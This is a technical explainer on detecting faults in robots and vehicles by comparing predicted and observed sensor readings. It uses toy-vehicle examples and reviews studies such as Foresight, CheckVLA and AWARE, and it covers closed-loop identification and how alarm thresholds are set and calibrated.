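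The second training stage is meant to reduce blur. The predictor is trained as the generator against a discriminator that predicts whether a frame is real and which of 15 steering commands belongs to it.

### Fifteen predictions per frame

Patel and colleagues predict a frame for each of 15 evenly spaced steering commands and find the command whose predicted frame is most similar to the observed one. The monitor then compares that command with the one actually sent. In effect, it estimates the command from the motion, which some later models learn to do directly. The simplest check would instead raise an alarm when the similarity between the predicted and observed frames is low.

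In an invented indoor example with seven of the 15 candidates, the controller sends 0.206 to steer right. Dissimilarity is (1 − S)/2, so it is 0 for identical frames.

| Candidate command | −0.017 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.169 | 0.206 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.112 |

The best match is 0.094, so the vehicle turned as if it had received less than half of the command. The difference between the sent command and the best match, 0.112, is again in units of steering. The method also tolerates disturbances that affect all the predictions equally. If the corridor lights dim and every dissimilarity rises by 0.05, the best match is still 0.094. But a fixed limit of, say, 0.13 on the dissimilarity for the sent command would trigger an alarm even in normal driving.

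The 15 candidate values limit the resolution. They run from −0.24 to 0.28 indoors, in steps of about 0.037, and from −0.52 to 0.56 outdoors, in steps of about 0.077. Even a predictor that always picks the closest candidate can be off by half a step, or about 0.019 indoors and 0.039 outdoors. The indoor candidates don't include 0, which is straight ahead. The two nearest are −0.017 and 0.020, so a vehicle that correctly drives straight still shows a small residual.

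The spacing of the grid of candidate commands makes small faults hard to detect at small steering angles. If a slippery floor halves the effect of a command of 0.2, the best match should move by almost three grid steps. At a command of 0.03, the same floor changes the effective steering by only 0.015, less than half a step. Patel and colleagues propose using several frames before deciding, which helps if the errors vary from frame to frame. A finer grid would also help, but each additional candidate requires another run of the predictor.

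### The overridden drive

Patel and colleagues simulated a steering failure because breaking a vehicle's steering on purpose is inconvenient. They used recordings of their two staged crashes, in which a driver overrode the controller. To test the command-to-sensor check, they paired the camera frames from these recordings with the controller's commands, which were correct but never reached the vehicle. In the late right turn, the data therefore show the controller commanding a turn while the vehicle continues straight.

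In the example frames from both drives, the frame predicted for the controller's command is no longer the best match in the last two of four frames. A plot of the late turn over time marks when the difference exceeds the threshold. On held-out frames from correct driving, indoors and outdoors, the best match agrees with the driver's command.

The method produces realistic camera images of a vehicle that doesn't follow its controller's commands, but it tests only the most obvious fault, since the vehicle did something completely different from what was commanded. A loose linkage or a wet floor would typically reduce the steering by a fraction, and Patel and colleagues didn't test whether the best match follows such a reduction. Both checks were tested on the same two crashes, so their results provide little independent support for each other. As with the sensor-to-command check, the results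 are plots without detection or false-alarm rates.

### Why predict features

Most of a camera frame has little to do with the command. Carpet texture, reflections and passers-by take up far more pixels than the slight shift that a steering command causes. A predictor trained on pixels has to model all of them, and it tends to produce a blurred average where the outcome is unpredictable. The pixel difference also weights changes by area, so a cloud that darkens the whole image counts for more than a mug that stayed on the table when the robot's hand went up.

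World models increasingly avoid this by predicting in a more compact form. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* traces the shift from Deep Visual Foresight, which predicts pixels, to systems such as PlaNet, which plans with compact internal states without having to turn them back into images. The survey concludes that a world model doesn't need to generate realistic observations if its internal state keeps the information needed for decisions.

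Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, apply this check to robots on long tasks. They explain that the command is needed to interpret what the camera shows, because an object resting on a table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after a command to lift it, and correct after a command to put it down.

Foresight has two large parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder, which has a billion parameters and was trained earlier on internet video, turns the last eight frames into features. The predictor uses these features and the robot's next action chunk to predict the features that will follow. It produces a list of features for each of 256 image patches, and Foresight averages these lists into one list of 1,408 numbers. Zhang and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and train the predictor on recordings of the robot to reduce the difference between predicted and actual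 features.

At runtime, Foresight passes its sequence of predicted features to a small classifier instead of comparing them directly with the observed features, as CheckVLA does. The classifier outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues train it on whole runs marked as successes or failures. It may still detect a mismatch between predicted and observed features, because each new prediction starts from fresh camera frames and the classifier also receives the earlier predictions. But it can also learn to associate certain scenes with failure, even if the robot and its surroundings respond exactly as predicted.

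Zhang and colleagues compared Foresight with several other failure detectors on three sets of simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranking score (ROC-AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one.

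| Tasks | Average steps per successful run | Balanced accuracy: Foresight | Best other detector | Ranking score: Foresight | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long (tabletop) | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long (tabletop) | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K (household) | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The ranking scores are a more reliable comparison than balanced accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues chose each method's threshold setting by its balanced accuracy in cross-validation, which tends to inflate that figure. On ranking scores, Foresight is about level with the best alternative on the two tabletop sets and somewhat better on the long household tasks. On real robot arms it scored from 0.79 to 0.93 and was the best detector in three of four settings, though in one of those it led by only 0.89 to 0.88.

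In principle, the plant responds to a command in the same way whichever controller sent it, so a check based only on commands and sensor readings should carry over from one controller to another. Foresight's detector adds a classifier to the prediction, and how well it carries over depends on the policies involved. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on runs of the policy π0.5 and tested it on a policy called ACT, it scored 0.94. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, it scored 0.56, hardly better than chance. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object, picks up another and then returns for the first, and that a detector trained on ACT treats this as a failure because its training runs included no such recovery.

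### How strong is the evidence against pixels?

Zhang and colleagues also replaced Foresight's world model, which predicts features, with Cosmos-Predict2.5, which generates video, and trained the same classifiers on its output. On LIBERO-Long, the ranking score with their best classifier fell from 0.89 to 0.84. They think failure detection probably doesn't need pixel-level details, which are hard to predict.

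The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Zhang and colleagues used the compressed form of the video that Cosmos works with internally, so no classifier in the comparison received pixels. They also averaged the Cosmos output down to 16 numbers, compared with 1,408 for the feature predictor. They adjusted only about 20 million of Cosmos's 2 billion parameters, but trained all 305 million of the feature predictor's parameters on the robot data. Any of these differences could account for a gap of 0.05. With the two simpler classifiers, the gap was 0.03 and 0.01.

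Averaging may also hide faults. If a robot drops a small screw, only two or three of the 256 patches may differ, and the average will hardly change. A monitor that compared patches separately would be more sensitive to small objects, but also to a shadow in one corner.

Using features doesn't make the check fast either. A single Foresight prediction takes 183 milliseconds on an H200, a graphics processor for data centres. The encoder takes two thirds of that time, and the classifier takes less than a millisecond. This is acceptable if the monitor runs once per action chunk, as Zhang and colleagues intend, but they acknowledge that it may be too slow for agile tasks. Choi and colleagues' equations run inside the drone's control loop and add at most 2.3 per cent to its running time.

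### A learned model of the machine's condition

Physical state can also be useful when the only sensors are cameras. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) monitored a model crane without connecting to it, as might be necessary at a port where old machines lack sensors or security rules forbid a connection. Their software converts the camera images into seven joint positions, including cable swing and load tilt, and estimates the operator's commands by tracking their hands. A neural network then predicts the next joint positions.

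AWARE adds a second network that estimates the crane's condition from the last 64 readings and commands, which cover a little over three seconds. Its output is a list of numbers representing properties such as motor strength and load. Beddow and colleagues trained both networks entirely in simulation, where they varied the strength of each motor between 50 and 150 per cent of normal. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction error is unusually large or the estimated condition is far from normal.

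If the predictor used the current estimate of the crane's condition, it would adapt to a fault and predict the faulty motion correctly, so the residual would disappear. For example, the toy vehicle reached 0.8 metres instead of 0.6 on the slippery floor, but a predictor that had adapted to half the steering effect would expect 0.8. AWARE therefore gives its predictor the condition estimated during normal operation. When Beddow and colleagues used the current estimate instead, the average precision of the prediction error alone fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with accurate readings. Average precision summarizes the quality of the alarms over all thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random signal scored 0.17 in this experiment.

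They recorded 240 movements of the real crane with five human operators. In 80 nothing was wrong. In 40 something struck the load or its cable, and in 120 one of the three motors ran at 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of its normal speed. Each movement was recorded twice, once with accurate motion-capture equipment and motor sensors and once with cameras alone:

| Basis of the alarm | Average precision, accurate readings | Average precision, cameras only |
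|---|---|---|
| Unusual readings, no prediction | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Prediction error of a tuned physics simulator | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| AWARE, prediction error | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| AWARE, estimated condition | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AWARE, both | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The method in the top row is close to a novelty detector, and it performs poorly because a crane with a weak motor still moves through ordinary positions. Prediction error works well with accurate readings but loses almost half its average precision with cameras only, because noise in the readings enters both the prediction and the comparison. The estimated condition is much less affected because it depends on a pattern over three seconds.

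The estimate and the prediction error also respond to different faults. A collision is brief and hardly changes the estimate, but it causes a large prediction error. A motor at 75 per cent causes only a small error at each step, but the estimate detects the steady loss. The estimate is less reliable outside its training conditions. It detected fewer cases with a motor at 0 per cent than at 25, even though a dead motor is the more serious fault. Beddow and colleagues could also use the estimate to identify which motor was weakened, and were right in 88 per cent of cases with cameras only.

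These results come from a single crane, and the team excluded recordings in which a marker or the load left the camera's view, which a real installation would have to handle. People operated the crane throughout, but the check uses the command and its effect, and a learned controller could send the same commands. A controller that moves the crane in ways no operator did could cause false alarms, and Beddow and colleagues name a change to a new, harmless operating point as a main limitation.

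### Choosing what to predict

Which readings to check depends mainly on which faults matter. If a robot arm closes its hand beside a mug and lifts, every joint moves exactly as commanded, so a check on joint positions detects no fault, but the camera shows the mug still on the table. If one motor runs at 75 per cent of its speed, a check on joint positions detects the fault within seconds. In a camera image, however, the arm is only slightly behind where it should be, and features averaged over the whole image may barely differ from those expected.

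General knowledge of images doesn't readily make up for missing measurements. Beddow and colleagues also gave a vision-language model short sequences of crane images and a prompt describing the kind of interference to look for. The model missed 21 of the 40 collisions, partly because it confused background objects with the crane. Some of the disturbances it missed were subtle but visible in the images.

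If a machine has reliable sensors for its own motion, a check on physical state is the obvious starting point. It needs few recordings if the physics is known, runs on a small processor, and gives its residual in degrees or metres. Predicting camera data makes sense for things those sensors don't measure, such as whether the hand is holding the mug. The same robot can run both checks at different rates, checking joint positions at every control step and the slower image features once per action chunk.

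## Whether the prediction depends on the command

A model can predict the next reading accurately without using the command. Its residual then does not test whether the plant carries out the command. This can easily happen when the training data come from a working controller.

In every nominal recording of the toy vehicle, the controller sends u = −0.8y. The true equation, y(next) = y + 0.5u, predicts each offset perfectly. But since u is always −0.8y, so does

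y(next) = 0.6y

which doesn't contain the command at all. Infinitely many other equations fit as well. For any number k,

y(next) = (0.6 + 0.8k)y + ku

gives 0.6y on every recording. Here k is how far the model expects one unit of command to move the vehicle. The true vehicle has k = 0.5, and the command-blind model has k = 0. A model with k = −0.5 even has the steering the wrong way round. Held-out recordings don't reveal the error if the same controller produced them, because all these equations make the same predictions there.

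Suppose that at y = 1 a software error makes the controller send +0.8, and a wiring error reverses the signal, so the actuator receives −0.8. The two errors cancel out, and the vehicle moves to 0.6 as it normally would. The true model predicts 1.4, so its residual is −0.8 and the monitor raises an alarm. The command-blind model predicts 0.6, so its residual is zero. If someone later corrects only the software, the vehicle will steer into the wall.

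| At y = 1 | Command sent | Command received | Next offset | True model: prediction | True model: residual | Command-blind model: prediction | Command-blind model: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wiring reversed | −0.8 | +0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Glare on the lens | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wrong command and wiring reversed | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

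The command-blind model detects reversed wiring as well as the true model does, so a developer who tests only this fault will find nothing wrong with it. But it also raises an alarm for the glare fault, in which the plant did exactly what the controller commanded. The equation y(next) = 0.6y describes the controller and the plant together, so its residual can come from either.

### Fitting a model while the controller is running

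Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, derive the same result for a general version of the toy vehicle. They point out that knowing the controller's formula doesn't help. They also show that if one fixed, noise-free controller produced the recordings, it is generally impossible to tell from them whether the fitted model is the true one. Forssell and Ljung (1999) return to the subject in *Closed-loop identification revisited*.

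Fitting methods based on correlations between commands and readings can fail in another way, by returning the inverse of the controller. For the toy vehicle, this would be y = −1.25u, which is the controller's formula solved for y and contains no information about the plant.

Nominal data are prone to these problems. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) says that normal operation with an active controller is probably the most common source of closed-loop data.

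The remedy is to vary the commands in a way that the readings don't determine. Gustavsson and colleagues suggest switching between two controllers. Suppose a second controller, u = −0.4y, drives the toy vehicle in some of the recordings. In those recordings, each offset is 80 per cent of the previous one, so the command-blind model, which predicts 60 per cent, is wrong. The general equation gives (0.6 + 0.4k)y, which equals 0.8y only if k = 0.5.

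Developers can also add a small random amount to each command. If they add or subtract 0.1, the command at y = 1 is −0.7 or −0.9, and the vehicle moves to 0.65 or 0.55. The command-blind model predicts 0.6 both times. If bumps in the floor also shift the vehicle at random, typically by 0.05 metres per step, the typical error in the estimate of k is about 0.05 after 100 steps and 0.005 after 10,000. Without the added amounts, bumps would not help, however many there were, because the controller would still respond to every offset y with the command −0.8y.

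A changing target is another source of variation. Course slides from Linköping University give it as an example of what can make closed-loop data informative enough, if the model is also flexible enough. The drone equations of Choi and colleagues probably benefit from this, because the requested roll angle depends on the flight plan as well as the drone's current roll.

Developers can safely add random steering to a slow indoor vehicle, but for motorway driving they would have to get the variation from a simulator or from differences between drivers. (Separately, engineers add secret variations to commands to expose attackers who replay old readings.) The variation in the data must also cover the commands the monitor will later encounter. If all the commands recorded at y = 1 lie between −0.9 and −0.7, the data don't show what +0.8 does. The toy equation still predicts the effect correctly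 because the plant is linear, but a neural network may not.

The camera monitor of Patel and colleagues has some protection against command-blindness. If its predictor ignored the command, the predicted frames for all 15 candidate commands would be the same and there would be no best match. On held-out frames, the best match agreed with the driver's command, so the predictor does use the command, but this doesn't show that it has learned the correct effect. On the toy vehicle, when nothing is broken, the best match is the command sent for every model with k other than 0. On the slippery floor, where the vehicle moves from 1 to 0.8, the best match under the true model is −0.4, half the command sent. Under a model with k = 0.1, it is 1.2, which is in the wrong direction.

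### Predictions during an action chunk

*CheckVLA* compares the same monitor with and without commands. The robot is a simulated mobile arm that does kitchen tasks. It carries out actions in chunks of 50, which take five seconds, and its policy receives no new camera images until the chunk ends. If a mug slips out of the robot's hand after one second, the robot continues for four more seconds as if it were still holding the mug.

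The monitor receives new images during the chunk, and an encoder turns each one into features. The world model takes the latest features, the remaining actions and the joint positions those actions should produce, and predicts the features for the next few steps. The parameters of both networks are frozen. The world model starts again from every new image, so its errors have little time to build up.

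The monitor measures the distance between the predicted and observed features, and scores it by how many standard deviations it is above the average distance in successful runs. For example, if that average were 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.05, a distance of 0.30 would score 2. A brief contact or something passing in front of the camera can cause a single high score, so a small network combines recent scores into a risk score. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

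The monitor's developers tested it on 1,080 simulated episodes, which they disturbed by pushing objects or the robot's base, briefly shifting the robot's joints, or moving objects elsewhere. Timely recall is the share of the resulting failures for which the alarm came after the disturbance and early enough for a corrected chunk to save the task. The developers also trained one world model without commands and another with commands shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. They set a separate threshold for each version, aiming for at least one false alarm in 5 per cent of successful episodes.

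| World model | Successful episodes with a false alarm | Timely recall | Time to spare for a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With commands | 4.8% | 77.9% | 1.3 s |
| Without commands | 5.3% | 48.6% | 0.6 s |
| With shuffled commands | 5.1% | 37.9% | 0.4 s |

This is good evidence that commands help, because the versions were tuned to nearly the same false-alarm rate and tested on the same episodes. The world model without commands is a fairer comparison than the one trained with shuffled commands. In principle, a network could learn to ignore shuffled commands and do as well as one that never received them. The shuffled-command model did worse, so the meaningless input probably interfered with its training.

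The world model with commands has a smaller advantage over other kinds of monitor. A classifier that uses the policy's internal features reached 68.6 per cent, well above the world model without commands, even though it runs only when the policy produces a new chunk of actions. Running it on every new image raised this to 73.1 per cent, but computing a score could then take 344 milliseconds, more than three times the interval between actions.

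The developers trained the risk network partly on disturbed runs, which gives it some advantage in the main test. When they left one kind of disturbance out of all training, timely recall for that kind fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, to around 70 per cent. Timely recall was also about 70 per cent on 186 failures that occurred without deliberate disturbance. All these results come from simulation, and the developers haven't tested the monitor on a real robot.

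### Running the same moment twice

*CheckVLA* tests separately how much the finished model relies on the command, because comparing training methods doesn't show this. The test ran the simulation twice from the same saved moment, once with the real actions and once with altered ones, such as opening the gripper where the robot would have closed it or replacing the movements of the base. It then checked whether the two predictions, taken together, were closer to their own outcomes than to each other's.

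On the toy vehicle at y = 1, the commands −0.8 and +0.8 lead to 0.6 and 1.4. The true model predicts both exactly, so its total error is 0 when each outcome is paired with its own command and 1.6 when the outcomes are swapped. The command-blind model predicts 0.6 for both commands. Its total error is 0.8 under either pairing, so using it to match outcomes to commands is no better than chance.

The world model was right in 79.5 per cent of 2,572 such pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It did best when the base movements changed (82.1 per cent) and worst when the gripper did (74.8 per cent). The model therefore uses the command, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the actions themselves from that of the expected joint positions, which also carry information about the command.

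A model can also pass the test while substantially underestimating the size of the effect. A toy model with k = 0.1 predicts 0.6 and 0.76. Its total error is 0.64, compared with 0.96 if the outcomes are swapped, so it passes even though it predicts a difference of only 0.16 metres between the two commands, a fifth of the actual 0.8. Developers should therefore also compare the predicted difference with the actual one.

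A real machine can't repeat exactly the same moment with a different command, but developers can give the predictor the same sensor readings with a different command and see whether its prediction changes. If it doesn't, the predictor is ignoring the command. If it does, developers still need recordings with varied commands to check whether the change is correct.

### Edited recordings

A test can also overstate how much using commands would help on a running machine. In PushT, a simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) uses recordings of this task to test monitors that inspect a planned sequence before a robot carries it out. Each 3.2-second sequence contains the pusher's positions and the commands, which are its target positions. Five neural networks predict each next position from the current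 position and command. The residual score is the largest difference between their average prediction and the position in the sequence.

The test uses 700 unchanged sequences and 5,250 edited ones. Four of the six types of edit change the positions, for instance by adding a brief bump or a delay. The other two reverse or shift some of the commands. ROC-AUC is the ranking score from the Foresight comparison, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The residual had a ROC-AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.592 for a score based only on how abruptly the positions change.

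Every edit changes either the positions or the commands and leaves the other as recorded, which breaks the relation between them. The residual measures exactly this relation, as Or acknowledges. The positions-only score doesn't change when only the commands are edited, as in a third of the edited sequences. If it performs at chance on those, it must average about 0.64 on the rest to reach 0.592 overall, so it was weak even when the positions had changed.

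On a running machine, changing either the command or the sensor reading usually changes the other. Suppose a recording shows the toy vehicle at y = 1, receiving a command of −0.8 and moving to 0.6. If someone edits only the command, to +0.8, the true model predicts 1.4 and the residual is −0.8. But if a faulty controller sends +0.8 while driving, the vehicle moves to 1.4 and the residual is zero. The edited recording looks like a plant fault, or like the double fault in the table above. Such an edit is a valid test for a plan whose positions and commands may disagree, but it gives little indication of how often the residual would detect a fault in a controller that is driving.

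The positions-only score checks for unusually large changes and doesn't predict the next position. A network that predicted each position from the previous few, without using the command, would probably detect more of the edits to the positions. The gap between 0.592 and 0.982 therefore combines the benefit of prediction with the benefit of knowing the command. The comparison in *CheckVLA* separates the two benefits better, since both of its versions predict.

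### Faults that appear only with certain commands

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. One of the faults depends directly on the command. When the policy fires the main engine, the lander moves more than normal in that step, and it moves normally in all other steps. The study compared detector scores after the fault began with scores from the same time steps of a fault-free run.

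A group of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and command did best, but its ROC-AUC was 0.636. The same detector reached 0.927 when the movement was too large on every step. With the command-dependent fault, it raised no alarm in the 334 steps after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score in a separate set of normal data, which keeps false alarms rare but makes the detector slow to detect faults.

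Part of the low score probably comes from the benchmark labelling every step after the fault starts as faulty, even when the main engine is off. If the engine fires on 30 per cent of steps, a detector that classifies each step perfectly would score about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A monitor could do better by averaging its residuals separately for each command, because the average for the main engine would rise while the others stayed normal.

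Detectors that ignore the command can also perform best on actuator faults. When the lander's engines repeated an old command instead of following the new one, the best detector was one that only measures how unusual the current state is. It reached 0.919 because the lander soon drifted into unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that such a detector can identify actuator faults. Their recordings contain the command the policy sent and store the executed command separately. A monitor needs the sent command, because in the toy vehicle's double fault, a monitor that received the executed −0.8 would predict 0.6 and detect no fault.

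*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), by the same researchers, adds a model that works backwards. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and command, and a reverse model estimates the current state from the next state and the same command. The score starts from the difference between how well the two models fit. Some steps are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction is meant to remove this shared difficulty. The detector then measures how far the difference is from its normal value at that time step and averages the result over 20 steps.

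Across six simulated environments, this score had an average ROC-AUC of 0.958, the highest of 15 detectors. But adding the reverse model did not significantly improve on a forward model with the same averaging. The forward model alone raised alarms faster, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using it without the reverse model. The double fault in the toy vehicle suggests a reason. The forward model predicts 1.4 instead of 0.6, an error of 0.8. The reverse model starts from 0.6, subtracts the effect of the +0.8 command, and estimates a previous offset of 0.2 instead of 1. This is also an error of 0.8, so subtracting one error from the other removes the evidence of the fault.

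Commands made only a small difference in this comparison. Removing them lowered the score by about 0.01, to 0.949, and delayed the alarm by six steps. In an early trial with a single policy and less careful scoring, the gain from including commands had appeared to be 0.09. Three of the four faults in the main comparison corrupt the readings, which a detector can often notice without knowing the command. The command-dependent fault was left out because it failed the team's suitability checks in four of the six environments.

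The policies probably also reduced the gain. Apart from some added randomness, they give the same command whenever they receive the same reading, so a model that isn't given the commands can largely infer them from the readings, as it can on the toy vehicle. The kitchen robot's commands are harder to infer from its current camera image, because the policy may have chosen them up to five seconds earlier, before the mug slipped.

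## Turning disagreement into an alarm

Both checks produce a score at every step, and a monitor needs a rule for when a score is high enough to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold taken from nominal data. In one example, the threshold was the 571st smallest score from 600 unchanged PushT sequences. The other 29 scores were higher, so about 5 per cent of normal sequences can be expected to trigger an alarm.

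A robot that checked one 3.2-second sequence after another would apply this threshold 1,125 times an hour. Although the threshold seems strict, it would raise about 54 false alarms in that time.

### False alarms per hour

A camera monitor that runs at 10 frames a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If 1 per cent of normal frames exceed the threshold, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Control engineers also express the false-alarm rate as the average run length, the average number of readings between false alarms. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) explains that this is the inverse of the false-alarm rate, so 1 per cent corresponds to 100 readings.

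To average one false alarm an hour, the monitor can raise a false alarm on only 1 in 36,000 frames. Developers can't set a threshold that strict from a short recording, because even an hour of correct driving contains only about one frame above it. A higher threshold also delays the alarm, and weak faults may never reach it. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

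The monitor can also wait for several exceedances in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, the chance that three given frames all exceed the threshold would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the vehicle would drive for about 28 hours between false alarms.

But frames aren't independent. Glare that spoils one frame usually spoils the next, a tenth of a second later. If 80 per cent of exceedances are followed by another in the next frame, the 360 exceedances an hour come in about 72 bursts. Of these, 64 per cent last at least three frames, so the rule still raises about 46 false alarms an hour.

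The vehicle also travels further before the alarm if the monitor waits for more frames. Two additional frames take 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle travels 0.3 metres at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second and 6 metres at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second. If the monitor waits for ten exceedances in a row, the vehicle travels 27 metres on the motorway in the extra 0.9 seconds.

A deliberate wait can make up almost all of the detection time. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a safety system that waits 2,000 milliseconds before reporting a sensor fault, so that brief noise doesn't trigger an alarm. The measured detection time was 2,010 milliseconds. The same system detected a hung processor in 2 milliseconds.

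A window can also make a monitor more cautious. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated factory where radio tags and cameras both locate workers. The monitor accepts a worker's position only if the two measurements have stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for the last half second. A single larger gap during that time makes the monitor reject the position, and the safety controller then treats the worker as having moved as far as a person could.

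### A cumulative sum

A rule that needs three exceedances in a row misses a fault that shows up in only two frames out of three. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up the evidence. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, credit it to Page and give the recursion

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − b)

Here r(k) is the size of the residual at reading k, and the bias b is a number somewhat above the normal average of r(k). The sum starts at zero. When it exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero.

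Suppose the toy vehicle's residuals normally average 0.05 metres, with b = 0.08 and τ = 0.2, and a weak fault begins at the third reading:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual r | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| r − b | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The sum exceeds 0.2 at the sixth reading. A threshold of 0.2 on single readings would have missed the fault, and a count of consecutive readings above a limit would have reset at the low fourth reading.

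The bias determines which faults the sum can detect. A steady residual of 0.18 adds 0.1 to the sum per reading and triggers an alarm on the third reading. A residual of 0.1 takes eleven readings, and one of 0.07 never triggers an alarm, although it is above normal. If developers lower the bias b to 0.03 to detect the smaller fault, the sum grows by 0.02 per reading even when nothing is wrong, and the monitor raises a false alarm about every ten readings. As Murguia and Ruths point out, a higher threshold only delays these alarms.

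The threshold is harder to choose for a cumulative sum than for single readings. If the noise follows a bell curve, a formula gives the single-reading threshold for any desired false-alarm rate. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* notes that the cumulative sum has no such formula, though numerical approximations can be as accurate as needed. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes extensive simulation as the usual way to find the threshold.

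*CheckVLA* shows how much accumulated evidence can help. Its risk network uses the last 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. When the developers used only the latest score, timely recall fell from 77.9 to 66.1 per cent at almost the same false-alarm rate.

### One score per episode

If a robot works in separate episodes, developers can avoid the problem of dependent frames by keeping only the highest score from each successful episode. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* does this with 19 successful runs of each task and uses the highest of the 19 peak scores as the threshold.

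The number 19 is used because the next successful run brings the total to 20. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, chance of exceeding all the others and triggering a false alarm. This holds however the frames within a run depend on each other.

This method is conformal prediction, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos also used for lists of commands. Developers sort the peaks from n successful runs in ascending order and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target rate. A target of 1 per cent requires at least 99 successful runs, because with fewer the position exceeds the number of peaks.

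A constant threshold treats every moment of a task alike. *CheckVLA* uses one that changes over the episode:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + q σ(t)

Here μ(t) is the mean risk score at time t in successful episodes, σ(t) is its standard deviation, and q is a fixed multiple. The developers estimated μ and σ from 200 successful episodes. For each of 400 other successful episodes, they calculated the maximum number of standard deviations by which the risk exceeded the mean. For a target of 5 per cent, q is the 381st smallest of these 400 values.

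Suppose q is 3. While the robot drives across the kitchen, the mean risk might be 0.10 with a spread of 0.02, so the threshold is 0.16. When it grasps something, the mean might be 0.30 with a spread of 0.10, so the threshold is 0.60. A risk of 0.25 triggers an alarm during the drive but not during the grasp.

A threshold that varies over time works only if episodes reach the same stage at about the same time. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold instead, because changed conditions can slow a robot down so that it grasps when the threshold is at the low level meant for driving.

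The measurements don't show whether a constant or a changing threshold is better. In *CheckVLA*, a constant threshold had more false alarms than a changing one (7.1 against 4.8 per cent) and lower timely recall (71.5 against 77.9 per cent), but the developers had tuned the constant threshold by hand instead of calibrating it the same way as the changing one. On the surgical robot's wrist camera, a constant threshold detected 95.6 per cent of failures with 2.5 per cent false alarms, while a changing one detected 87.5 per cent with no false alarms.

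### What the calibration bounds

The conformal threshold limits unnecessary first interventions. With a target of 5 per cent, at most 5 per cent of successful episodes should contain any alarm, if they are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. An average *CheckVLA* episode lasts 39 seconds, so a robot working successfully without a break would complete about 92 an hour and make four or five unnecessary corrections. By comparison, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame would interrupt 98 per cent of such episodes if frames were independent.

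The bound doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it perfectly.

The bound also doesn't apply to any alarm after the monitor's first intervention. In the calibration episodes, the monitor recorded its scores without intervening, so once it corrects the robot's plan, the rest of the episode is no longer like those recordings.

It also doesn't apply to successful episodes under new conditions, such as a different kitchen. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains that no calibration can limit false alarms there without failure data or assumptions about how conditions will change.

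Even under unchanged conditions, the 5 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. With 19 runs, the actual rate can be much higher. It exceeds 10 per cent if all 19 peaks are below the level that one successful run in ten exceeds, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. With *CheckVLA*'s 400 episodes, the actual rate will usually be between 3 and 7 per cent.

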